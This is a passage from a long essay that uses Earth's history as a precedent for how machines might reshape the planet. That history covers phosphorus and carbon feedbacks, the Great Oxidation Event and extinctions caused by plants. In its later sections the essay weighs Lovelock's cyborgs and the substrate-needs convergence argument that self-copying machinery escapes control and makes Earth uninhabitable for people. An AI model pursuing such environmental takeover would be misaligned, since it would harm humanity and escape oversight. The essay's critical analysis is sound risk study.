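The phosphorus loop that keeps oxygen steady can also destabilize the climate. Hülse and Ridgwell (2025) modelled the aftermath of a massive release of carbon dioxide in *Instability in the geological regulation of Earth's climate*. Warming washes more phosphorus off the land and into the sea, where it feeds plankton. The plankton take up carbon dioxide and carry carbon to the sea floor when they die. But warm water holds less oxygen, and the decaying plankton deplete it further. As oxygen falls, the mud on the sea floor releases phosphorus but keeps the carbon. That phosphorus feeds more plankton, whose decay removes still more oxygen.

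In the model, this burial of organic carbon could outweigh silicate weathering and cool the planet far below its starting temperature, even into an ice age. Cooling immediately slows the supply of phosphorus from the land, but the mud keeps releasing what it already holds, so plankton continue removing carbon dioxide after the excess is gone. In Bernstein's *Carbon cycle flaw can plunge Earth into an ice age* (2025), Ridgwell compares this to an air conditioner whose thermostat is in another room.

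Some geological evidence supports this. Ridgwell told Live Science in *Hidden, supercharged 'thermostat' may cause Earth to overcorrect for climate change* that sediments from past warm episodes contain huge amounts of organic carbon and very little phosphorus, so the phosphorus must have gone back into the water. He added that nobody fully understands how the sediments release it.

The size of the overshoot depends on the initial balance between weathering and organic burial, and on how much oxygen the ocean contains. Hülse and Ridgwell found the instability greatest at intermediate oxygen levels, presumably because a well-oxygenated sea floor retains its phosphorus and one badly depleted of oxygen has little phosphorus left to release. Today's ocean has plenty of oxygen, so they expect a mild overshoot. According to Live Science, the phosphorus loop could remove human carbon emissions within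 about 100,000 years, whereas weathering would take 500,000 to a million, and the next ice age might then arrive on time instead of late. Ridgwell told Bernstein that the cooling won't come "fast enough to help us out in this lifetime".

### Sixty million years of buried carbon

Rickaby, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Shelf-invading low-oxygen waters control Cenozoic organic carbon burial rates*, looked for the same interplay of carbon, phosphorus and oxygen in the geological record. They worked out how much of the carbon entering sea-floor sediments was organic and how much was limestone. Organisms prefer the lighter form of carbon, so burying their remains leaves the ocean, and the limestone that forms in it, richer in the heavier form. Geochemists express the amount of heavy carbon as δ, in parts per thousand above or below a standard. The organic share is:

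f = (δ_in − δ_limestone) / (δ_organic − δ_limestone)

Here δ_in is the value for carbon arriving from volcanoes and rivers, which the researchers take to be −6. If limestone is at +2 and organic carbon at −22, the share is −8 / −24, or one third, which is close to the average over the period. They compared this share with sea level, phosphorus in deep-sea mud, and iodine in fossil shells, which indicates how much oxygen the water held.

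Sea level matters because most organic carbon ends up on continental shelves, the shallow sea floor around the continents.

| Sea level compared with today | Phosphorus in the water | Low-oxygen water | Burial of organic carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 m higher | Scarce, because wide shelves trap it | Absent | Low, around a fifth of buried carbon |
| 10 to 40 m higher | Most plentiful, because shelf mud releases it | Touches the shelves | High, up to about 35% |
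| Lower than that, as now | Plentiful | Lies deeper than the shelves | Lower again |

Between about 50 and 30 million years ago, when the climate was hot and the seas were high, plankton were short of phosphorus and buried little carbon, which may have helped keep carbon dioxide high. As the climate cooled and the sea fell, plankton buried more carbon, which cooled the planet further. So plankton amplified the change over this part of the range. The amplification is limited because growing ice sheets eventually lower the sea so far that the low-oxygen water moves off the shelves and the mud releases less phosphorus. In a world that already has ice sheets, the same mechanism opposes modest warming, since a small rise in sea level brings the low-oxygen water back onto the shelves.

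The pulses of extra burial lasted up to five million years but increased total carbon removal by only about 20%, too little to freeze the planet. Tom Wood says in the University of Oxford's *Falling Sea Levels Helped Remove Carbon from Earth's Atmosphere* that the climate cooled over millions of years "without spiralling into a Snowball".

Rickaby and colleagues also think the range of sea levels that favours high burial has narrowed over Earth's history, as plankton evolved mineral shells, the low-oxygen layer moved deeper, and the climate became more stable. That would fit Lenton's expectation that upheavals caused by life grow rarer. But the reconstruction relies on oxygen measurements from only two neighbouring drill sites in the South Atlantic, and the researchers treat the incoming carbon as constant because they have no good way to tell how it varied. They also suggest that a colder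 climate, which washed less phosphorus off the land, could also explain the low burial at low sea levels.

### Plants against soils

Some of life's feedbacks are much faster. Before industry, land plants took up about 65 billion tonnes of carbon a year, roughly 700 times what volcanoes supply, and decay returned nearly all of it. Hain (2025) lists this near-balance as one of four that a stable carbon cycle requires. If growth and decay differed by one part in 700 year after year, the difference would equal the whole volcanic supply.

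*Conditions for instability in the climate–carbon cycle system* (Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues, 2025) examines what could upset the balance. Its model covers the air, the ocean and carbon on land, but leaves out the slow exchange with rocks. Living things respond in two opposing ways in the model. Extra carbon dioxide makes plants grow faster and store more carbon, which counteracts the increase. Warming makes soil microbes break down dead matter faster, about twice as fast for every 10 °C, and the carbon dioxide they release adds to the warming.

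A positive feedback does not always run away. If each degree of warming causes another half a degree, an initial degree grows to 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds 2. Warming has no such limit if each degree causes at least one more. Clarke and colleagues calculated how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually have to warm the planet for the carbon cycle to run away. At today's carbon dioxide level, the threshold is about 6 °C if the extra gas doesn't help plants, and about 11 °C if it helps them a great deal. Most estimates of the actual warming from a doubling are near 3 °C, although a few recent climate models come close to 6. At the lower carbon dioxide level of the last ice age, the threshold was only about 4.5 °C if extra gas didn't help plants.

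Plants therefore give the present climate a wider margin of safety. But the danger they protect against comes mainly from soil microbes, and a lifeless land surface would have neither plants nor microbes, so we can't credit life with the whole margin.

Plants still help within decades. Land and ocean together have absorbed about half of the carbon dioxide that people have emitted, and plants did their part simply by growing. This absorption has slowed the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide but not stopped it, and the air now holds about 50% more than it did before industrialization.

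In 1987 Lovelock and three colleagues proposed a biological thermostat that might have acted even faster. Plankton give off a sulphur gas that can help clouds form, so a warmer sea with more plankton might produce brighter clouds that cool it. Patricia Quinn and Timothy Bates reviewed two decades of research in 2011 and concluded that the evidence did not support the proposal.

### What Earth's record can tell us about competing agents

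Earth's long habitability is good evidence for regulation by organisms only if a planet without such regulation would probably have become uninhabitable. Suppose a planet regulated by its organisms has an 80% chance of staying habitable for as long as Earth has, and someone starts out 50% confident that Earth is such a planet. If chemistry alone would give a 5% chance, Earth's record should raise that person's confidence to 94%. If chemistry alone would give a 60% chance, their confidence should rise only to 57%. These percentages are invented, but the lifeless-Earth model moves us towards the second case, and observer selection weakens the evidence further.

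The oxygen record remains stronger evidence because the feedbacks that stabilize oxygen need organisms. It is a fair example of competitors regulating a shared condition without aiming to, at levels people could breathe. This happened because the organisms' growth depends on fire and phosphorus supply, which both change with oxygen. The same regulation would continue under a population of machines only if something tied the machines' growth to oxygen in a similar way, or if they left enough plants and plankton in place.

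The chemical thermostat would keep working whoever controlled the planet, since it needs only volcanoes, rain and exposed rock. Its weakness is the fourth condition, acting in time. Burning fossil fuels now releases more than 100 times as much carbon each year as volcanoes do. Over the long run, weathering and burial remove about as much carbon as volcanoes supply, so even if warming doubled their rate, the extra removal would offset less than 1% of fossil fuel emissions. If machines changed the air as fast as people do, or faster, the thermostat would be no better at offsetting the change.

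## What happened to existing life when newcomers changed the environment?

Organisms now help keep oxygen levels steady, but oxygen was a waste product when it first entered the air, and few of the microbes alive then could use it. Several times since, a new kind of organism has spread and changed the conditions for everything else alive. These events are the closest precedents in Earth's history for the arrival of a large population of machines.

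Organisms that killed other life in these upheavals did not necessarily start them. Algeo and Shen (2023), in *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, separate the ultimate cause of an extinction, which starts the chain of events, from the proximate cause, which does the killing. They compare this to a person who catches Covid, the ultimate cause, and dies of congested lungs, the proximate cause. Similarly, bacteria can produce the poison in an extinction that volcanoes began.

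### How cyanobacteria took over

Geologists call the first lasting rise of oxygen in the air, about 2.4 billion years ago, the Great Oxidation Event. Before then, the air held less than a hundred-thousandth of today's oxygen, and the sea contained a lot of dissolved iron. Some bacteria already used sunlight for photosynthesis, taking the electrons they needed from dissolved iron, hydrogen or hydrogen sulphide. Cyanobacteria evolved a way to take electrons from water, which is never scarce in the sea, and released the leftover oxygen.

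This did not make them immediate winners. Splitting water takes more energy, and iron or sulphide in the water may interfere with it. Even today, the older kinds dominate where there is light but no oxygen. Olejarz, Iwasa and colleagues (2021), in *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics*, modelled how cyanobacteria could have taken over all the same. In their model x₁ is the abundance of the older photosynthesisers, x₂ is that of cyanobacteria, and F, P and Z are the amounts of dissolved iron, phosphate and oxygen. Leaving out a trickle of migrants from elsewhere, the equations are:

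dx₁/dt = x₁ × F × P − x₁

dx₂/dt = c × x₂ × P − x₂

dF/dt = f₁ − F − x₁ × F × P − F × Z

dP/dt = f₂ − P − x₁ × F × P − x₂ × P

dZ/dt = a × x₂ × P − b × Z − F × Z

Both groups need phosphate, but only the older one needs iron. The supplies of iron and phosphate are f₁ and f₂. Cyanobacteria reproduce at a rate set by *c* and release oxygen at a rate set by *a*. The parameter *b* measures how fast geological processes remove the oxygen. The term F × Z represents rusting, in which oxygen combines with dissolved iron and removes it from the water.

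While iron is plentiful, the older photosynthesisers use up so much phosphate that cyanobacteria cannot replace their dead. They keep the newcomers out as long as:

f₁ − f₂ > c − 1/c

As Earth's interior cooled, the iron supply probably fell and the phosphate supply probably rose. In one of the researchers' examples, *c* and *a* are 10 and the phosphate supply is 80, so cyanobacteria start to spread when the iron supply drops below 89.9. If *b* is 100, oxygen disappears quickly and the takeover is gradual. The two groups share the water until the iron supply falls to 82.6, and more iron would bring the older group back. If *b* is 80, enough oxygen stays in the water to rust the iron away. Cyanobacteria then take over suddenly, and the older group cannot return unless the iron supply rises above 98.8.

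The units are arbitrary, and Olejarz and colleagues assume that the older photosynthesisers had the early advantage because their modern relatives do. The older group loses in the model because cyanobacteria release oxygen, which removes the iron that their rivals need but cyanobacteria don't. No microbe in the model dies of oxygen poisoning. This pollution helps cyanobacteria compete, and the more they spread, the faster the iron disappears.

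### A delay of hundreds of millions of years

Cyanobacteria, or ancestors that could already make oxygen, existed long before the air changed. Rocks preserve signs of brief, local oxygen from 2.9 billion years ago or earlier. *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation* (Horne, Goldblatt and Kump, 2025) considers an origin as early as 3.5 billion years ago. In its model, an earlier origin lengthens the delay before oxygen builds up in the air.

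Throughout this time, volcanic gases, dissolved iron and other substances, which geologists call sinks, reacted with the oxygen about as fast as microbes released it. If cyanobacteria release 9 units of oxygen a year and the sinks can absorb 10, no oxygen accumulates. If the sinks shrink until they can absorb only 8, one unit accumulates every year, even though the cyanobacteria still release 9.

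In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025), Andrew Watson, who built Daisyworld with Lovelock, describes how the real oxygen sinks may have shrunk as the supply of reactive material from Earth's interior fell and hydrogen escaping to space left the surface more oxidised. Once oxygen passed a few parts per million, it rose quickly to perhaps 1% of the atmosphere and never fell back to its old level. In an earlier model that Olejarz and colleagues describe, the jump happens because enough oxygen creates an ozone layer. The ozone blocks the ultraviolet light that had been driving reactions between oxygen and methane, so the oxygen lasts longer.

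Geologists still disagree about which sink weakened enough to let oxygen build up. *Mantle data imply a decline of oxidizable volcanic gases* argues for volcanic gases but acknowledges that the reasons for the delay remain unknown. There may also have been no organisms that consumed oxygen at first. *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* dates the enzymes that organisms use to breathe oxygen to after the gas had begun to build up. If that is right, oxygen resembled the waste gases that ended many runs of ExoGaia because no microbe had yet evolved to eat them.

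### How many microbes died?

According to Algeo and Shen, there is scant evidence that the first lasting rise in oxygen caused a mass extinction of microbes. Microbes leave few fossils, and those few rarely show which species they belonged to. Algeo and Shen still think it reasonable to infer a mass extinction, because oxygen damages cells that have no protection against it. Popular accounts describe mass death. In Discover's *Earth's First Stable Dose of Oxygen Nearly Ended All Life*, the biogeochemist Simon Poulton says one could call it "the biggest poisoning event of Earth's history".

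Genetic reconstructions suggest that some microbes living 3.5 billion years ago had enzymes that could neutralise some of oxygen's more damaging forms, according to a separate article in Eos. Cyanobacteria were the first to be exposed to oxygen because they made it inside their own cells. *How did life survive Earth's great oxygenation?* (2016) proposes that they coped by repurposing existing proteins and evolved better protection later. Like the daisies that evolved to prefer heat, cyanobacteria adapted to the change they were causing, so it put no pressure on them to stop producing oxygen.

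A modern comparison gives a rough idea of how oxygen may have harmed the older microbes. *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* compares two communities at a sulphur-rich spring. The microbes living without oxygen were extremely diverse, and those in water exposed to oxygen were much less so. The researchers argue that oxygen caused the difference, and that it may have curtailed ancient lineages in the same way across the planet. We can't infer from one spring how many lineages died out.

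The best-measured collapse came at the end of the Great Oxidation, about 2.05 billion years ago. Hodgskiss, Crockford and colleagues (2019), in *A productivity collapse to end Earth's Great Oxidation*, studied crystals of the mineral barite from islands in Hudson Bay. Reactions high in the atmosphere leave oxygen gas with slightly less of the rare isotope oxygen-17, and fresh oxygen from photosynthesis reduces this shortfall. The crystals preserve a larger shortfall than today's air has, so photosynthesis must have been weak when they formed. They calculate that photosynthesis had fallen by more than 80%, and they attribute the fall to a shortage of nutrients such as phosphorus rather than to poisoning. Photosynthesis stayed low for roughly the next billion years.

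The organisms that declined this time were probably the cyanobacteria themselves. Peter Crockford, who led the study with Malcolm Hodgskiss, writes in *Uncovering a decline in Earth's adolescent biosphere* that the fall may have been anywhere from fivefold to more than two-hundredfold. He avoids the word "extinction" because we will probably never know which species, if any, died out.

### Oxygen and ice

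Oxygen may also have frozen the planet. The Sun was about 19% weaker than now, and the air may have held a thousand times as much methane as today, according to *Extreme sensitivity in Snowball Earth formation to mountains on PaleoProterozoic supercontinents*. Oxygen turns methane into water vapour and carbon dioxide, which traps much less heat per molecule than methane. Around this time, ice sheets spread almost to the equator.

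For years nobody could tell whether the oxygen or the ice came first. *The Great Oxidation Event preceded a Paleoproterozoic "snowball Earth"* uses sulphur isotopes from Russian rocks to date the oxygen to between 2,501 and 2,434 million years ago, before the global freeze. The methane explanation requires this order, but the order doesn't rule out other causes. *Timing and tempo of the great oxidation event* (2017) attributes both the start and the end of the glaciations partly to vast volcanic eruptions. Fresh lava removes carbon dioxide as it weathers, which cools the climate. Harada, Miura and colleagues (2025), in *Redox Dynamics of the Atmosphere and Oceans*, still call the precise relationship between oxygen and the ice unclear. In their model, the ice leads to more oxygen. The climate recovers about 100,000 years after a thaw, and oxygen then rises for another one to ten million years.

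The evidence that organisms supplied the oxygen is about as good as evidence from that age can be. Organisms probably also helped cause the ice, along with other factors. People could not have breathed the air for a very long time. *From manganese mineral evolution history to atmospheric oxygen reconstruction* reports that oxygen reached its modern level only about 420 million years ago, two billion years after it began to rise.

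### Later upheavals

Ice reached the tropics again about 715 and 635 million years ago, and researchers disagree about whether life was responsible. In the biological explanation, which Watson sets out, fungi and lichens colonised the land and broke up its rocks, speeding the weathering that removes carbon dioxide. Geophysical explanations attribute the cooling to the break-up of a supercontinent, or to continents gathered in the tropics, where rocks weather fast. Janhunen, Kaartokallio and colleagues (2007) combine the two in *Biological Feedbacks as Cause and Demise of Neoproterozoic Icehouse*. They attribute the period's general coldness to life but think the positions of the continents probably account for the glaciations themselves.

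The case that land plants caused mass extinctions is stronger. Algeo and Shen argue that they caused two of the five largest since animals became common. Small, moss-like plants spread before the Late Ordovician extinction, about 445 million years ago, and trees and the first seed plants spread before the Late Devonian ones, about 370 to 360 million years ago. Roots broke up rock, and rivers carried the released nutrients to the sea. The nutrients caused blooms, oxygen loss and carbon burial, much as in Hülse and Ridgwell's model, and the resulting cooling ended in brief ice ages. Most of the victims lived in tropical seas. Carbon isotopes from both periods record heavy burial of organic carbon and long cooling, which fits plants better than asteroid impacts or giant eruptions, since those release carbon and usually warm the planet.

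Algeo helped propose this explanation in 1995, so he is not a neutral judge of it. Nobody has found an important new plant appearing just before one of the extinctions. Critics also object that plants took tens of millions of years to spread, while the extinction pulses lasted between 50,000 and a few hundred thousand years. Algeo and Shen answer that species spread in jumps. Modern invaders cross a continent in 10 to 1,000 years, and seeds let plants leave wet lowlands for the dry interiors of continents. In a weaker version of the hypothesis, plants only stressed sea life, and something else caused the extinctions. Algeo and Shen prefer the strong version but want more research.

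Ward's favourite mechanism is hydrogen sulphide. Scientific American reports that the poles warm until they are almost as warm as the tropics, and the ocean stops mixing, so oxygen reaches only the top layer. Below it, bacteria that live without oxygen multiply and give off hydrogen sulphide, which poisons animals and destroys the ozone layer. "This is life killing itself off," Ward says. He expects such a catastrophe when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,000 parts per million, compared with roughly 430 today.

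But in Ward's own account, volcanoes supply the carbon dioxide that starts the process. Algeo and Shen attribute the worst extinction, about 252 million years ago, to eruptions in Siberia that warmed the planet by more than 10 °C. They count sulphide as a secondary cause of death, alongside heat and lack of oxygen. So bacteria made a volcanic disaster worse, but the evidence that they started it is poor. The bacteria also weren't newcomers, since they belonged to the oxygen-avoiding life that had lost its place at the surface two billion years earlier. Their habitat grew when the sea lost its oxygen.

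### Polluters who know what they are doing

The fossil-fuel economy is the only case in which the agents understand their effect on the environment. The geologist Matthew Warke (2020) compares it with the Great Oxidation Event, when life also pumped uncontrolled amounts of "waste gas" into the air. The cause is not in serious doubt this time, because the carbon isotopes in the air match the fuel records.

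Algeo and Shen place human activity in the same class of causes as cyanobacteria and land plants. They estimate that it has so far driven perhaps 1% or 2% of species to extinction, at a rate probably a thousand times the natural one, first through hunting and now mainly through habitat loss. They expect climate change to become a leading cause over the next century or two.

Knowing about the warming has not been enough to stop it. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from industry would warm the planet. Governments signed a treaty on climate change in 1992, but yearly emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since. Whoever burns the fuel gets the energy, but the resulting warming affects everyone, and much of it comes decades later.

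People have done better with ozone. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy it, and production has almost stopped. It helped that only a few companies made these chemicals and that they could soon sell substitutes. Everyone involved, including the companies' directors, also had a reason to act because they could foresee that the extra ultraviolet light would harm them.

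| Episode | What changed | Who gained | Who lost | How long recovery took | Did the old conditions return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Oxidation Event, from about 2.4 billion years ago | Oxygen rose from almost nothing to perhaps 1% of the air | Cyanobacteria, then life that breathes oxygen | Microbes that needed iron or could not tolerate oxygen | They never regained the surface | No, except in refuges |
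| Global glaciations, about 715 and 635 million years ago | Ice reached the tropics | Possibly lichens and fungi beforehand, and animals afterwards | Most life near the surface | Millions to tens of millions of years | The warmth did |
| Spread of land plants, about 445 and 370–360 million years ago | Seas lost oxygen and the climate cooled | Land plants | Mainly tropical sea life | Millions of years, and longer for reefs | In the sea, mostly; the land stayed green |
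| Siberian eruptions, about 252 million years ago | Extreme heat, and seas short of oxygen | Sulphide-producing bacteria | Most animal species | Roughly 5 to 10 million years | Largely, but without the lost species |
| Fossil fuels, since about 1750 | Carbon dioxide up by about half | People who use the energy | Other species, and people exposed to heat and flooding | For carbon dioxide, hundreds of thousands of years if left to rock weathering | Not yet |

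### Ward against Nicholson

Ward sees such episodes as evidence that life is self-destructive. "It evolves to produce oxygen and kills off almost everything," he told Eos in 2024. He also disputes that upheaval makes life more diverse in the long run. He says diversity comes from long periods of stability, and he points to coral reefs, which hold the most species where they have gone undisturbed longest.

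Arwen Nicholson, who co-wrote the disturbance study in which the surviving worlds ended up with more life, replied in the same article that "unlocking oxygen allowed life to become more complex" and that this is why we are here. She conceded that the change "would have been really bad" for a microbe of the time. She thinks life can't become more complex without some such upheaval.

Both of them are more confident about the microbes' deaths than the evidence allows, and Ward overreaches when he blames microbes for most mass extinctions. Algeo and Shen attribute two of the five largest to volcanoes, one to an asteroid and two to plants. But they also suspect that nearly every major step in evolution, from photosynthesis to life on land, set off an extinction, which is close to Ward's view of innovation. Scharf (2020) goes further than either in *Self-Terminating Biospheres*, suggesting that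 life may regulate itself well in one locality but badly once it fills a planet, so that most biospheres die young. This is a conjecture, and we can't test it with only one surviving planet.

Ward and Nicholson can both be right about oxygen, because Ward counts losses among the organisms alive when the air changed, while Nicholson looks at what the biosphere eventually became. Animals benefited enormously from oxygen, but they appeared more than a billion and a half years after it did, and the microbes that died in the meantime did not benefit. "Self-destructive" is a misleading word for what cyanobacteria did, since most of the damage fell on other organisms, and cyanobacteria are still among the most abundant organisms in the sea.

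If machines changed the air or the climate to suit themselves, humans would be in the position of those older microbes. Something more complex might follow and have good reason to be glad of the change. Nicholson's point would then hold again, but that would not save any humans. We find it easy to share her view of oxygen partly because we descend from organisms that benefited from it.

### How far the comparison holds

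Nicholson points out that some of the older microbes survived in deep water with little oxygen, and their relatives still live in mud, swamps and the insides of animals. They did not have to defend these refuges. Cyanobacteria need light, so they did not compete for dark mud, and decay in the mud used up oxygen before it could spread far. People live on the surface, on the land and beside the fresh water that industry also uses. A refuge for humans would have to be a place that machines neither altered nor had a use for, or one that people could defend.

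Some microbes that can't tolerate oxygen even benefited from its rise. A cow's stomach is an oxygen-free chamber full of microbes, and it exists only because cows breathe oxygen. The microbes digest grass that the cow can't digest without them. On this model, people might live in surroundings that machines maintained for their own reasons, but only while people were useful to the machines.

The changes also differ in scale and speed. After the first cyanobacteria appeared, traces of oxygen came and went for hundreds of millions of years, which gave other microbes time to evolve defences. An industrial economy can change the air in a century. Humans can't evolve defences that quickly, but unlike microbes, they can deliberately build shelters, filter air and move.

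The largest difference is that microbes could not foresee the change or bargain over it, whereas people can do both and AI agents could too. The fossil-fuel case suggests that foresight and bargaining may not prevent the damage, even when polluters have to live in the climate they are changing. Machines unharmed by heat could predict the warming perfectly and still keep causing it.

Cyanobacteria released oxygen for hundreds of millions of years with almost no effect on the air, because iron and volcanic gases absorbed it. A new industry can likewise look harmless while soil or sea absorbs what it releases. Its record during that time is a poor guide to what will happen once the soil or sea can absorb no more. People can measure how much capacity remains, provided they know what is absorbing the waste.

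## Would machines need the conditions that humans need?

Cyanobacteria could keep releasing oxygen for hundreds of millions of years because the gas did them little harm. Machines could likewise keep altering the air and climate unless the changes harmed them too. Such harm is the first of the four conditions for spontaneous protection. Lovelock expected intelligent machines to need a cool planet, as people do, and to preserve life because life keeps the planet cool. The systems theorist Forrest Landry and the AI safety organiser Remmelt Ellen argue instead that machines need surroundings that would kill people, and that selection would gradually produce them on Earth.

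### Lovelock's machines

Lovelock published *Novacene* in 2019, the year he turned 100, with the journalist Bryan Appleyard. The title is his name for a coming epoch in which machines think thousands of times faster than people and design their own successors. He called these machines cyborgs, although they would be wholly electronic. The core of the book, as described by Appleyard, in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, comes down to four premises:

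1. Cyborgs will be about as vulnerable to heat as people are.
2. The Sun is growing brighter, so something has to keep Earth cool.
3. Living things are the best means of keeping it cool.
4. Cyborgs will understand this and act on it.

Lovelock concluded that cyborgs would preserve life, including people. In passages in The Ecologist's *Gaia, cyborgs and the memory industry*, he wrote that self-interest would make them "eager to maintain our species as collaborators". But he thought AI that evolves on military platforms could be deadly to people and other organic life.

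The premise about heat is only partly right. Computers need cooling, and a hotter climate makes cooling more expensive. But processors commonly run at 60 to 90 °C, and a cooling system only has to move their heat to something colder. Nvidia designed its Vera Rubin servers to work with cooling water at 45 °C. A person in humid air at that temperature would soon die. A defender of Lovelock could answer that a hot, wet planet would also corrode metal and damage power lines, which would give machines some reason to prefer a cool Earth. But machines could still run, at greater expense, in conditions that people could not survive.

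The brightening Sun gives machines hardly any reason to keep the Earth cool. The Sun's output rises by about 1% in 100 million years, and Appleyard reports that Lovelock expected the Novacene to last about a century. In that time the output would rise by roughly one part in a hundred million. According to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, he also had a more pressing reason for cooling, because he thought a cooler planet would better withstand shocks such as a severe volcanic eruption.

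Even machines that wanted a cool planet might not need life to provide it. Life's effect on rock weathering takes many thousands of years to cool the planet, and the lifeless-Earth model stayed mild without it. Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere would work much faster, and the researcher Wake Smith estimated in 2020 that it would cost about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling. By comparison, the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025. Lovelock himself expected cyborgs to use other kinds of geoengineering, and he imagined huge transmitters at the poles that would cool the planet by beaming energy into space.

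In a review for UnHerd, the science writer Tom Chivers asks why such powerful machines would keep Earth recognisable. He suggests they could strip away the warm atmosphere or turn the whole planet into processors and memory banks. These possibilities are extreme, but they show that machines could meet a need for cooling without preserving forests and oceans.

Machines could need forests and oceans without needing people. Plants, soil organisms and plankton do most of what living things do to regulate the climate, while people are currently warming it. Lovelock wrote that cyborgs would need people "initially at least", and that they might exhibit live humans as Kew Gardens exhibits plants. UnHerd quotes him as expecting that in the end "organic Gaia will probably die".

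The fourth premise also makes the argument very different from Daisyworld, because Lovelock's cyborgs work out what the planet needs and try to supply it. Any benefit to people would still be spontaneous if the cyborgs cooled Earth for their own sake, but not if they kept people alive as collaborators.

Cyborgs that understood the problem would still have to settle who would pay to solve it. Lovelock treats them as a single party with one interest, but a cyborg that paid to cool the planet would also be cooling it for its rivals. Reflective particles might be cheap enough for one rich cyborg to pay for alone, in which case it would pick the temperature that suited its own machines.

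### The argument from selection

Landry and Ellen call their argument substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the physical material that a system consists of, which for machines is mainly silicon and metal, and for people mainly water and carbon compounds. Landry developed the argument and Ellen has done most to publicise it. Will Petillo's summary, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, divides it into nine steps, which reduce to these:

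1. No system, however intelligent, can predict all the effects of what it does.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades and copies its own parts will therefore change in ways that it did not foresee.
3. Some of the changed parts will happen to be better at getting themselves maintained and copied, and selection will spread them.
4. Preventing this would take more control than any system can have.
5. The needs of silicon machinery are incompatible with those of living things.
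6. Machinery will outcompete living things.

Landry and Ellen conclude that self-sustaining machinery will eventually make Earth uninhabitable for people, whatever goals it starts with. Most AI safety research tries to give AI systems goals that suit people, which researchers call alignment, but Landry and Ellen argue that alignment would not last. They treat even a single superintelligent AI as a population of parts, much as a body is a population of cells. The immune system kills most cells that turn cancerous, but a few escape and may kill the body. Landry estimates that machine parts would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years.

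### Can engineering outpace selection?

Commenters on Petillo's summary thought the claim about control was the main crux. One pointed out that human engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by building in backups and spare capacity, so that small errors cancel instead of accumulating. The commenter argued that a superintelligent AI should be better at this than people.

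Such protection can be very strong for stored software. An engineer can compute a 256-bit checksum, a short number derived from every bit of a file, and compare it with the value computed from the original file. The chance that random damage leaves the checksum unchanged is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, which is negligible. Thousands of copies could check one another and shut down any that differed, leaving almost no altered copies for selection to act on.

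Defenders of the argument reply that a checksum can protect the file that controls a factory without protecting the river beside it. They say machines with intact software can still cause harm through their interactions. They cite Boeing, which had strict inspection rules and had faced years of extra scrutiny after two fatal crashes. In January 2024 a panel still blew out of one of its aircraft in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. The defenders add that inspection selects for faults it cannot detect, since those are the ones that remain.

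This reply shows that some errors escape control, which few engineers would deny. Landry and Ellen also need to show that errors accumulate faster than anyone can correct them, and that they tend towards conditions lethal to people. The Boeing case is poor evidence for that, because regulators grounded similar aircraft within a day and inspectors checked the bolts on all of them.

But the correction worked because everyone from the airline to the regulator cared that passengers could have died. Petillo similarly argues that humans have some hope of keeping industry from ruining the environment because they depend on it and have seen local collapses, whereas machines would have no such built-in incentive. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, and it needs no theory about the ultimate limits of control, because even a perfectly controlled factory could keep poisoning a river if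 nobody who ran it needed the river.

Critics also ask why machines would stay on Earth when the rest of the solar system has plenty of sunlight and metal. Defenders answer that the machines would not decide as a group, so even if some left, others would remain, and those near existing mines and factories would multiply more easily. Similarly, an invasive species stays in Australia even though there are other islands. That is a good answer if nobody can enforce a rule against staying, but it assumes that the machines could not coordinate. An AI with firm control over its copies might order them to leave.

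Space would also be a difficult place to run machines. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proposes moving computing off Earth to keep its heat away from living things. It notes that a vacuum insulates well, so an orbiting data centre could lose heat only by radiation. Cooling several gigawatts of computing would take radiator fins spanning several square kilometres. Competing machines would move there if it were cheaper than staying, and the price would not reflect the benefit of sparing Earth their heat.

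The claim of impossibility goes furthest beyond the evidence. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the theory, says a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life is "impossible in principle". Petillo aims only to show that the danger is plausible, and leaves it to others to prove the claim about control. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, one of the theory's defenders replied with a long plea for patience. Another reader suspected that any such proof would rely on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens. Petillo denies this, but nobody in the exchange compares the speed of harmful change with the speed of correction, even though the dispute depends on which is faster.

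### Deadly indoors

Petillo considers it uncontroversial that machines and living things have incompatible needs, because makers of silicon wafers use temperatures and chemicals that would kill people. Silicon melts at about 1,414 °C, but the furnaces that melt it stand inside buildings, with workers a few metres away and towns nearby. Warming the outside air from 15 °C to 40 °C would barely help such a furnace. Machines would have reason to change the planet's air or climate to suit themselves only where that was cheaper than enclosing the equipment.

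Competition would also discourage machines from changing the environment to suit themselves. If one machine removed oxygen from the atmosphere to stop its parts from rusting, its rivals' parts would also rust more slowly, even though the rivals had done none of the work. Kirchner's objection to Gaia therefore applies equally to changes that would suit machines but kill people.

This objection does not apply to by-products. A factory releases heat and waste gases while making something useful, and it takes up land that could be farmed. Competition can spread such factories for what they produce, even if the damage to the planet helps none of them. So the threat to people comes less from machines remaking Earth to suit themselves than from side effects that don't matter to them. The risk to the conditions humans need depends on which changes would also harm the machines.

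### Variable by variable

In this table, machines "notice" a loss if they work less well or cost more to run. The second column describes current technology, and the third leaves out the needs of human staff.

| Condition | What machines need now | What they could do without | Would they notice its loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Air at roughly 18 to 27 °C in most data centres, or cool liquid | A mild climate, if they had better cooling | Yes, as rising bills, long before failure but often after people were in danger |
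| Oxygen | None for computing; some for engines and power stations that burn fuel | All of it, with nuclear or solar power | Hardly, and they would have fewer fires and less rust |
| Humidity | Air damp enough to limit static electricity and dry enough to limit corrosion | Suitable outdoor air, if they sealed their equipment | Indoors, yes; outdoors, mainly through corrosion |
| Water | Water for cooling, for many power stations and for making chips | Most cooling water, if they used more electricity | Yes, where supplies are short |
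| Farmland | None directly | All of it | No, and they might prefer it as a site for solar panels |
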